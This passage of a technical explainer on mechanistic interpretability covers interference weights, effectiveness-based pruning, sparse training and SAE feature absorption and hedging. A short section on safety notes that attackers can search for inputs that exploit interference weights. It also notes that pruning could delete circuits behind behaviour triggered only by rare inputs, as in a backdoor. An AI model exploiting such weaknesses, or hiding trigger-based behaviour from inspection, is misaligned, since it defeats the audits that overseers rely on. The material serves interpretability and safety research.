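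In their example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The model's *logits*, the scores it gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities, are sums of contributions from three paths. The direct path runs from the current token and its position straight to the output. The second runs through the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the third runs through the MLP, the layer's block of neurons. None of the paths gives "E" its highest score. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

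Some of these odd preferences may be useful elsewhere. For example, "ATION" would be right after "IN" in COMBINATION. No such explanation works for "utions", but this can't be seen from the size of the weight. Turner and colleagues had to check the training data to find out.

### Weight superposition

When two parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, the virtual weight between them is a dot product. "IN" adds its embedding vector to the stream, and each possible output has an unembedding vector that reads its logit from the stream. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million of these token-to-logit weights. The vectors have only 256 entries each, so the two sets together contain about 2.1 million numbers, too few for training to adjust every weight independently. Any change to the vector for "IN" that raises its weights to "T" and "E" also changes its weights to every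 other token whose unembedding vector overlaps with theirs.

This is *weight superposition*. If features share too few dimensions, the weights between them are packed together as well, even if we have identified every feature correctly. In the pentagon network, we know all five features exactly, and we can read the network as a circuit that copies each one to its matching output. That circuit needs only five connections of strength 1, but the matrix WᵀW has 25 entries. The other 20 are overlaps between different features, which are by-products of the packing.

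Training does little to remove a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions". The gradient on the logit of a wrong token equals the probability the model gives that token. If the other paths already keep the probability of "utions" close to zero, the gradient on the weight is also close to zero, however large the weight is.

### Two definitions of interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, gave two definitions of the unwanted connections. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weight and an ideal weight, roughly the one the model would have if it could train every connection separately. Under the second, a weight is an interference weight if removing it alone does not raise the loss.

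The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same connection. Suppose a connection's ideal weight is 1, but packing has reduced its actual weight to 0.7. Under the first definition, the connection contains interference of −0.3, while under the second it is real, because removing it would raise the loss.

The first definition is also harder to justify than it looks, because it treats a packed weight as an ideal part plus noise. In a counterexample from Olah and colleagues, two features lie in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding the two ideal weights would give 4. Turner and colleagues use the second definition.

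The idea came from puzzling results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper that extracted features from a one-layer language model with an SAE. The researchers looked at how strongly each feature promoted each output token. A feature for Hebrew text had sensible connections to Hebrew tokens, but also many connections that made no sense. When Batson plotted the weights of one model against those of another, the pattern suggested that some connections were shared and others were accidents of the training run.

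Olah and colleagues reproduced these patterns in a toy network that compressed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions. They trained it twice with different seeds. The connections the task required were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the required connections matched perfectly across runs, and the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

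This suggests training the model again and keeping only the connections that recur. This test can fail if both runs arrange their features in the same way, because the interference then recurs too. Olah and colleagues had to choose the settings of a later toy network carefully to prevent this. Stevinson and colleagues found nearly identical arrangements across seeds when the inputs were strongly correlated. The features of real text often are, so agreement between two language models would be weaker evidence than agreement between two toy networks.

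It would be much simpler to discard small weights. In the 100-feature toy that nearly works, but in the 2023 model it did not. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, had real connections and interference weights of similar size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave a network a more complicated target,

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where *A* is a matrix of known connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs. They forced the network to pass everything through 16 dimensions. *A* consists of eight separate blocks of 16 by 16, and about one entry in ten within each block is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1. That makes roughly 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Some of the 205 are small, and some interference weights are larger than they are. A cut-off that removes the interference would therefore also delete part of the circuit.

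A weight can even be large because it never matters. In another of their toy networks, 200 features formed two groups, and features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Those weights made no difference on the data, so training did not push them toward zero.

### 331 million virtual weights

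The correct answers are known for the toy networks but not for a language model, so Turner and colleagues chose a model small enough for computationally demanding measurements. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters, and they trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which don't need interpreting. This makes the "utions" case more convincing, because a badly extracted feature can't be the cause.

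Many of the MLP's neurons are likely to be polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input using sparsely active units. Their transcoder has 4,096 of these units, which they call features. They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of endpoints. An endpoint is one of the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 transcoder features or 4,096 output logits.

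| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where a head attends | 104.9 million |
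| Total | 331.4 million |

Together, these weights reproduce the original model exactly, once the transcoder's error is added back. The weights can be fixed because the model has no normalisation layers, which would rescale the activations by a different amount on each input. The expansion multiplies the number of parameters by more than 100, so the virtual weights can't all be changed independently in the original model. The connection from "IN" to "utions" can be deleted from the list, but no edit to the original 2.9 million parameters would remove it and leave the other connections as they were.

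### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here *a* lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits, *p* lists the model's token probabilities, and E is the average over the data. Var_p is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the changes matter, and differences among tokens with near-zero probability matter very little. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula is called a Fisher estimate because the variance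 comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the logits.

For a weight *w* that runs to a single logit *j*, the formula simplifies to

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where *s* is the strength of the source. Two made-up weights show the consequence, both with a source that is active at strength 1. One adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and scores about 0.0000045. The other adds only 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%, and scores 0.08. The smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective.

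*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated. A negative value means that the model does better without the weight. For a weight to a single logit it is

E[log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if *j* is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

For "utions" after "IN", the term on the right is always zero, because "utions" is never correct there. The logarithm is always negative when the weight is positive. The weight therefore does harm every time "IN" occurs, though very little when p_j is very small.

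Most weights are less clearly helpful or harmful. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether it helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight over 537 million tokens. They calculated helpfulness for selected weights and for random samples, using up to a billion tokens.

### What the scores reveal about individual units

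The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer among the leading tokens. "T" and "E" were the top two, and the others were also plausible continuations in capital letters. This was hard to see from the raw weights because they differ so little in size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the biggest one, but the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the highest.

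Raw weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights are helpful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

Sorting by effectiveness does not always solve the problem. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, mostly French, yet its largest raw weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of the most harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones near the top, because effectiveness does not account for whether an effect is good or bad.

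Large weights can also mislead when another path cancels their effect. One feature fires mainly on the line breaks in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, although the large weights alone would suggest that it tracks position in the text.

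The weights that matter are smaller positive ones and larger negative ones. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code at both spaces and line breaks. Spaces and other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, which block the signal, while the line-break token has a weak positive weight and lets it through. Turner and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the effectiveness ranking, which placed the negative weights at the top.

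### How much can be removed

Across the whole model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights include both helpful and harmful ones, and the least effective weights do almost nothing.

Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model hadn't seen. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) per token, compared with 8.32 for assigning equal probability to all 4,096 tokens.

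| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Pruning by raw size did far worse at every level. But even the bottom row leaves 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When 99% of the weights were removed, leaving roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed badly.

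A better score might allow deeper pruning, so Turner and colleagues used helpfulness to estimate how much deeper it could go. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, but noise around zero would also make about half the averages positive. After they excluded every weight whose confidence interval included zero, tens of percent of the sample still had positive helpfulness. If all of those weights have to stay, no method of choosing weights will produce a model that a person could understand.

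We can keep far fewer weights if we give up those that help only slightly. An estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. For the full model, 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. The estimate is rough because it depends on about 190 weights in the sample and adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing millions together could have a different effect.

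Turner and colleagues therefore call the model dense, and they suspect that the problem is the *basis*, the set of units they draw connections between. Suppose a model has learned the rule that any of 1,000 word-ending tokens can be followed by any of 2,000 word-beginning tokens. Written as connections between tokens, the rule takes 2 million weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 1,000 weights into the first unit, 2,000 out of the second and one between them. Pruning can't find this shorter description, because all 2 million weights are helpful and none is interference.

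This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet found a basis in which this model is sparse. The transcoder still had several polysemantic features, and the four attention heads probably each have more than one function. Decomposing the weights themselves might yield better units, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether that approach separates intended connections from interference when the interference is known.

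### Weighting connections by coactivation

Effectiveness and helpfulness take too much computation to calculate for a large model. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so 30 million features would have 900 trillion of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they connected were never active together. The researchers turned to scores based on coactivation, which take less computation.

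*Expected residual attribution* (ERA), which they adopted from earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues, multiplies the virtual weight V_ij, from feature *j* to feature *i*, by the average strength of *j*, counting only inputs where *i* is active. *Target-weighted* ERA (TWERA), their own variant, gives more weight to inputs where *i* is strongly active. With x_j and y_i for the strengths of the two features,

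ERA = V_ij × E[x_j × (1 if y_i > 0, otherwise 0)]

TWERA = V_ij × E[x_j y_i] / E[y_i]

Both scores are zero for features that are never active together, which removes the most obvious interference. Neither can detect connections that switch their target off, such as those from the whitespace tokens that block the line-break feature, because inputs don't count when the target is inactive. Effectiveness avoids this problem for connections into a feature by recalculating the target with the weight removed. A tiny weight can also score highly under ERA or TWERA if its two features are often active together. Turner and colleagues nevertheless found that effectiveness and expected attribution gave quite similar results in the one-layer model, and they think finding a better basis is more important than refining the score.

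Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, found that a replication of the toy network with 128 features could be improved further. Their method learns a score for each virtual weight. At each training step it picks a random number *k*, mostly keeps the *k* highest-scoring weights while suppressing the rest, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Ranking weights by these scores worked far better than ranking them by raw weight, ERA, TWERA or coactivation frequency. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full toy network, which confirms that some of the discarded weights were harmful together as well as individually.

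An *attribution graph* doesn't need a global score because it describes one prompt at a time. It records how much each active feature contributes to the other active features and to the output. Inactive features contribute nothing, so most interference weights never appear. Olah and colleagues write that this was the main reason for developing the graphs.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the two approaches on the prompt "The team completed all". For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does. In the graph for the prompt, the largest contribution came from the word "all", closely followed by a feature in layer 18. The layer-18 feature also had a strong connection in the raw weights, so the raw weights contained useful information mixed with noise.

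However, each graph explains only one prompt, and a connection missing from it may be essential for another prompt. The graphs may also misdescribe the computation. They often rely on *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy network with a known logical circuit, that such a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The output is still correct, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

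### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model with few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few inputs and outputs, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

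They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they learned which units to keep and fixed the rest at their average activations. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the information from the second neuron to the end of the string.

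Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit, which distinguishes nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long enough list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as flat. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the method on simple English stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning could find circuits that the original model didn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with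 "he" and "she" as the correct words, needed about ten nodes.

The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one circuit, the original attention head attended to the name earlier in the sentence, while the pruned head attended equally to every word, and the circuit produced the answer another way. Some units also changed meaning, such as one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

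The most telling experiment used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

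Part of the explanation is that a pruning method that searches for low loss can delete components that had been cancelling the effects of others, and so create behaviour the full model never had. The learned scores from Arora and colleagues could go wrong in the same way. They could check their ranking against the known matrix *A* in their toy network, but this isn't possible in a language model. A reply to Drori's post suggests removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, because a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing.

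Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The replication also replaced the removed units with zeros instead of averages, and Drori thinks in hindsight that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' correct prediction about long lists is still evidence for that circuit.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training with evidence that doesn't depend on extracting a circuit for one task. A language model wrote a short account of when an individual weight matters, and the researchers tested the account on new text from the full training distribution. They counted 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models as interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100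 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

### Interference weights and safety

Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment research may be able to ignore interference weights, because these weights are essentially noise and can probably be left out of a description of what the model has learned. They add that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny", and that whether people can read a whole model may depend on it.

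The one-layer model gives some support to this suggestion, since its harmful weights have little effect on average over ordinary text. But a weight's effect depends on how likely its target already is. Suppose the weight from "IN" adds 3 to the logit of "utions", which multiplies the odds by about 20. If the odds would otherwise be one in 20 million, they rise to one in a million, which is still too low to matter. On a strange input that had already raised the probability to 5%, the same weight would raise it to about 50%. Anyone who wants to make a model misbehave can search for such inputs, and the attacks that Stevinson and colleagues built from overlapping directions worked in much this way. Work on how a model behaves under attack therefore has to include interference weights.

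Removing weights with low effectiveness can also discard real circuits along with the noise. Turner and colleagues removed 85% of the weights by dropping those with an effectiveness below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A connection that changes the predictions by 0.05 nats, but is used on only one token in 100 million, has an average effectiveness of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and would be removed. Losing it would hardly affect predictions on ordinary text, but it would matter if the connection belonged to a behaviour that the model shows only after a rare trigger. To notice such a connection, researchers would have to measure effectiveness on inputs that contain the trigger.

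## The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Sparsity makes an SAE easier to read, but it can also cause errors. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE latent for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most of these words but not on "short", which the model has no trouble spelling. A more specific latent, for the word "short", supplies the S direction instead. They named this *feature absorption*.

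### The spelling experiment

The prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a *linear probe* for each letter, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

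Latent 6510 was the closest match for S in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. It detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but latent 1085 did. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

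To find out whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated one latent at a time and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed the S component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", but in the SAE that direction is part of a latent that anyone would label "the word short".

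### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors, *s* for "starts with S" and *w* for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct this activation in two ways.

| Latents used for "short" | Activations | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* and *w* separately | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent, (*s* + *w*)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

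The merged latent needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, the length of *s* + *w*. It reconstructs "short" perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty if the S latent stays off. Giving the S latent an encoder direction of *s* − *w* achieves this, because its activation is then 1 on other words starting with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the "short" latent has absorbed a fraction δ of the S direction, its decoder direction is proportional to *w* + δ*s*, the S latent's encoder direction is *s* − δ*w*, and the L1 cost of "short" is

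(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so the reconstruction term does not oppose the change. (In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the penalty falls from 2 to 1 because the merged decoder direction can grow longer than 1. The conclusion is the same.) A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out the underlying problem, which is that only the reconstruction term in the loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

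In a toy test with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared only between those two.

Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent has a fixed ratio of *s* to *w*, so it can't represent changes in their relative strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature vary in strength, its latent activated weakly to supply the rest of *s*. With both features at strength 1, the general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate.

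The check for contamination between overlapping latents, which compares one latent's encoder direction with the other's decoder direction, doesn't detect this. The S latent's encoder direction, *s* − *w*, is at right angles to the merged decoder direction, *s* + *w*, so the two latents seem cleanly separated. In a sense they are, since *s* and *s* + *w* can rebuild everything that *s* and *w* can. A better clue is that the S latent's own encoder and decoder directions are 45 degrees apart. This isn't proof, because an SAE that correctly compensates for real overlap also has encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions.

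### Splitting and other ways to save latents

*Feature splitting* occurs when several specific latents replace a general one. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one instead has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found a mild case in which one latent detected words starting with a lowercase "l" and another detected words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. In absorption, the general latent remains and seems complete, but it has exceptions that nobody would guess from its label.

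The same pressure can remove the specific latents instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when one shared direction for a family, such as fruit, becomes cheaper than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose *k* members of the family are present, and the shared direction misses a part of length α from each, with these parts at right angles. Using only the shared direction adds *k*α² to the squared error but saves *k* − 1 active latents. If each active latent costs λ, the shared direction is cheaper when

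λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. They call this absorption too, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones.

Sparsity can also lead to *feature composition*, where one latent stands for a combination such as "red triangle". Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, with two active for each object. Nine combined latents can describe the same objects with only one active at a time, so sparsity can favour them even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

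### How often absorption occurs

To count cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues first had to allow for harmless splitting. For each letter, they trained classifiers on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, as long as each addition raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that activated none of the chosen latents but that the probe classified correctly. They counted such a word as absorbed if ablating one latent affected the spelling much more than ablating any other, and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe exceeded 0.025. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

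Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Using a bigger SAE therefore doesn't fix the problem, because it has more specific latents that can fire in place of the general ones.

Chanin and colleagues regard their count as conservative. It misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the general latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later position. But the cosine threshold is very loose, since random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The automatic count also omits the step of removing the S component and ablating again, so some of the counted latents could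 affect spelling through something other than that component.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, using a version that needs no ablation. This version measures how much of the probe's reading comes from latents other than the main ones, so it also captures partial absorption. Both versions still depend on a probe trained with labels, so neither can detect that a latent fails to fire where it should if nobody has labelled the concept.

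### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Using a smaller SAE to limit absorption can introduce a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. This effect, called *hedging*, comes from the reconstruction error.

Their simplest example has two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. The general feature is present 25% of the time, and the specific one accompanies it in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the latent would track only the general feature. The average squared error would then be 0.05, because the reconstruction would omit the specific feature in the 5% of cases where it is present. Tilting the latent's direction about 13 degrees towards the specific feature reduces the error to 0.038. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the general feature is alone, but improves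 it more when both are present. The latent they trained had a component of the specific feature about a quarter as large as that of the general one, which matches this calculation.

Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy between features. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it. A stronger penalty did help in one case, where the correlation was weakly positive, because the extra component made the latent fire more often.

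| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | A specific feature that occurs only, or mostly, with a general one | Any correlated features |
| More latents | Make it worse | Make it better |
| Encoder and decoder directions | Change differently | Change alike |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, this training should remove from them the parts that the new latents now represent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE given the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

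Hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took its direction mostly from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. The old latent had contained a bit of "stylesheet", which would have been hard to see from its top examples.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One of the five was correlated with each of the others.

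An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The SAE moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated feature. This component became negative when they reversed the sign of the correlation, and was absent when there was no correlation.

Since these features don't overlap, interference can't explain the result. An SAE that can't activate every latent it needs reconstructs better if each active latent includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. In a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, about 11 features were present at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal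 sparsity, a standard comparison for SAE designs, would reject the SAE with the correct directions.

Too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 did not fully recover from the damage.

Adding superposition noise left the pattern intact. When the five features overlapped slightly, the SAE at an L0 of 1.9 showed the same positive and negative mixing, with somewhat noisier values. (At 1.8 the added noise distorted the SAE too much to be useful.)

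### Choosing L0

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a bit of the same popular feature, their directions should overlap more. They trained SAEs at a range of L0 values and calculated the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs *i* < *j*

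In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions.

They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so on this evidence they are too sparse. In the earlier spelling experiments, however, the cleanest first-letter latents appeared at lower values, with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. Those experiments covered only one task, and the best L0 varied by letter, but they are a reason not to treat 200 as a general answer.

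Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method for ruling out L0 values that are much too low, not for finding an exact optimum. The curve for Gemma 2 2B was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests no single L0 suits every latent.

The toy features also had directions unrelated to their correlations. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, related words such as "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions. If this is also true in language models, the SAE with the least overlap may not be the one with the right features. The method compares SAEs of the same model, so a constant amount of real overlap wouldn't matter, but nobody has tested the method on data with known features whose correlations determine their directions.

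### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged the latents in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. A larger group, which includes those latents, must do the same, and so on up to the full SAE. The loss is the sum of the errors:

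L = Σ_m ‖a − â_m‖²

where â_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. In their main experiment *m* took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the S latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a later one. The smallest group has to reconstruct *s* + *w* without the "short" latent. If the S latent is active, only *w* is missing and the squared error is 1, but if it is inactive, both directions are missing and the error is 2. Absorption now increases this error every time "short" appears. This only discourages absorption when the two latents are in different groups.

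Bussmann and colleagues showed this effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one without these gaps.

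On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The slightly worse reconstruction is what one would expect from a design that gives up the savings from absorption.

The side effect is hedging, because the smallest groups are narrow SAEs. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption and hedging can partly cancel, because absorption puts a negative component of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive one. They weighted each group's error separately. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of zero produced absorption, a very large one produced hedging, and 0.25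 gave almost perfect latents.

For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five groups, each weighted at a fixed fraction of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAE did better than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing and splitting, and absorption remained low. This weighting makes two errors cancel but doesn't remove them. The right weight depends on how often the features occur together, and Chanin and colleagues show that one weight can't always balance every pair. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

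### Benchmark results from 2026

Some of the original evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has weakened. Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains on two SAEBench scores that measure whether ablating a concept's latents affects only that concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and advised against using either. The evidence for the weighted version also rests partly on one of these scores. Chanin did not examine the absorption score, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is unaffected.

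Synthetic data gives independent support. The Matryoshka SAE scored best in *SynthSAEBench*, where about two thirds of the known features belong to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it generally still recovered features best when they varied correlations, hierarchy depth and other settings, although it explained less variance than other designs. Its performance dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents never fired.

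The benchmark's SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so we would expect hedging. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as we would expect if the SAEs were hedging. But F1 combines every kind of mistake, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the SAEs and supervised probes comes from hedging and how much from absorption or interference.

Newer designs have matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption without clearly beating them. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds an explicit hierarchy of latents, reports absorption and splitting similar to those of Matryoshka SAEs. In the same comparison, SAEs that select their latents one after another did worse on both than ordinary TopK SAEs.

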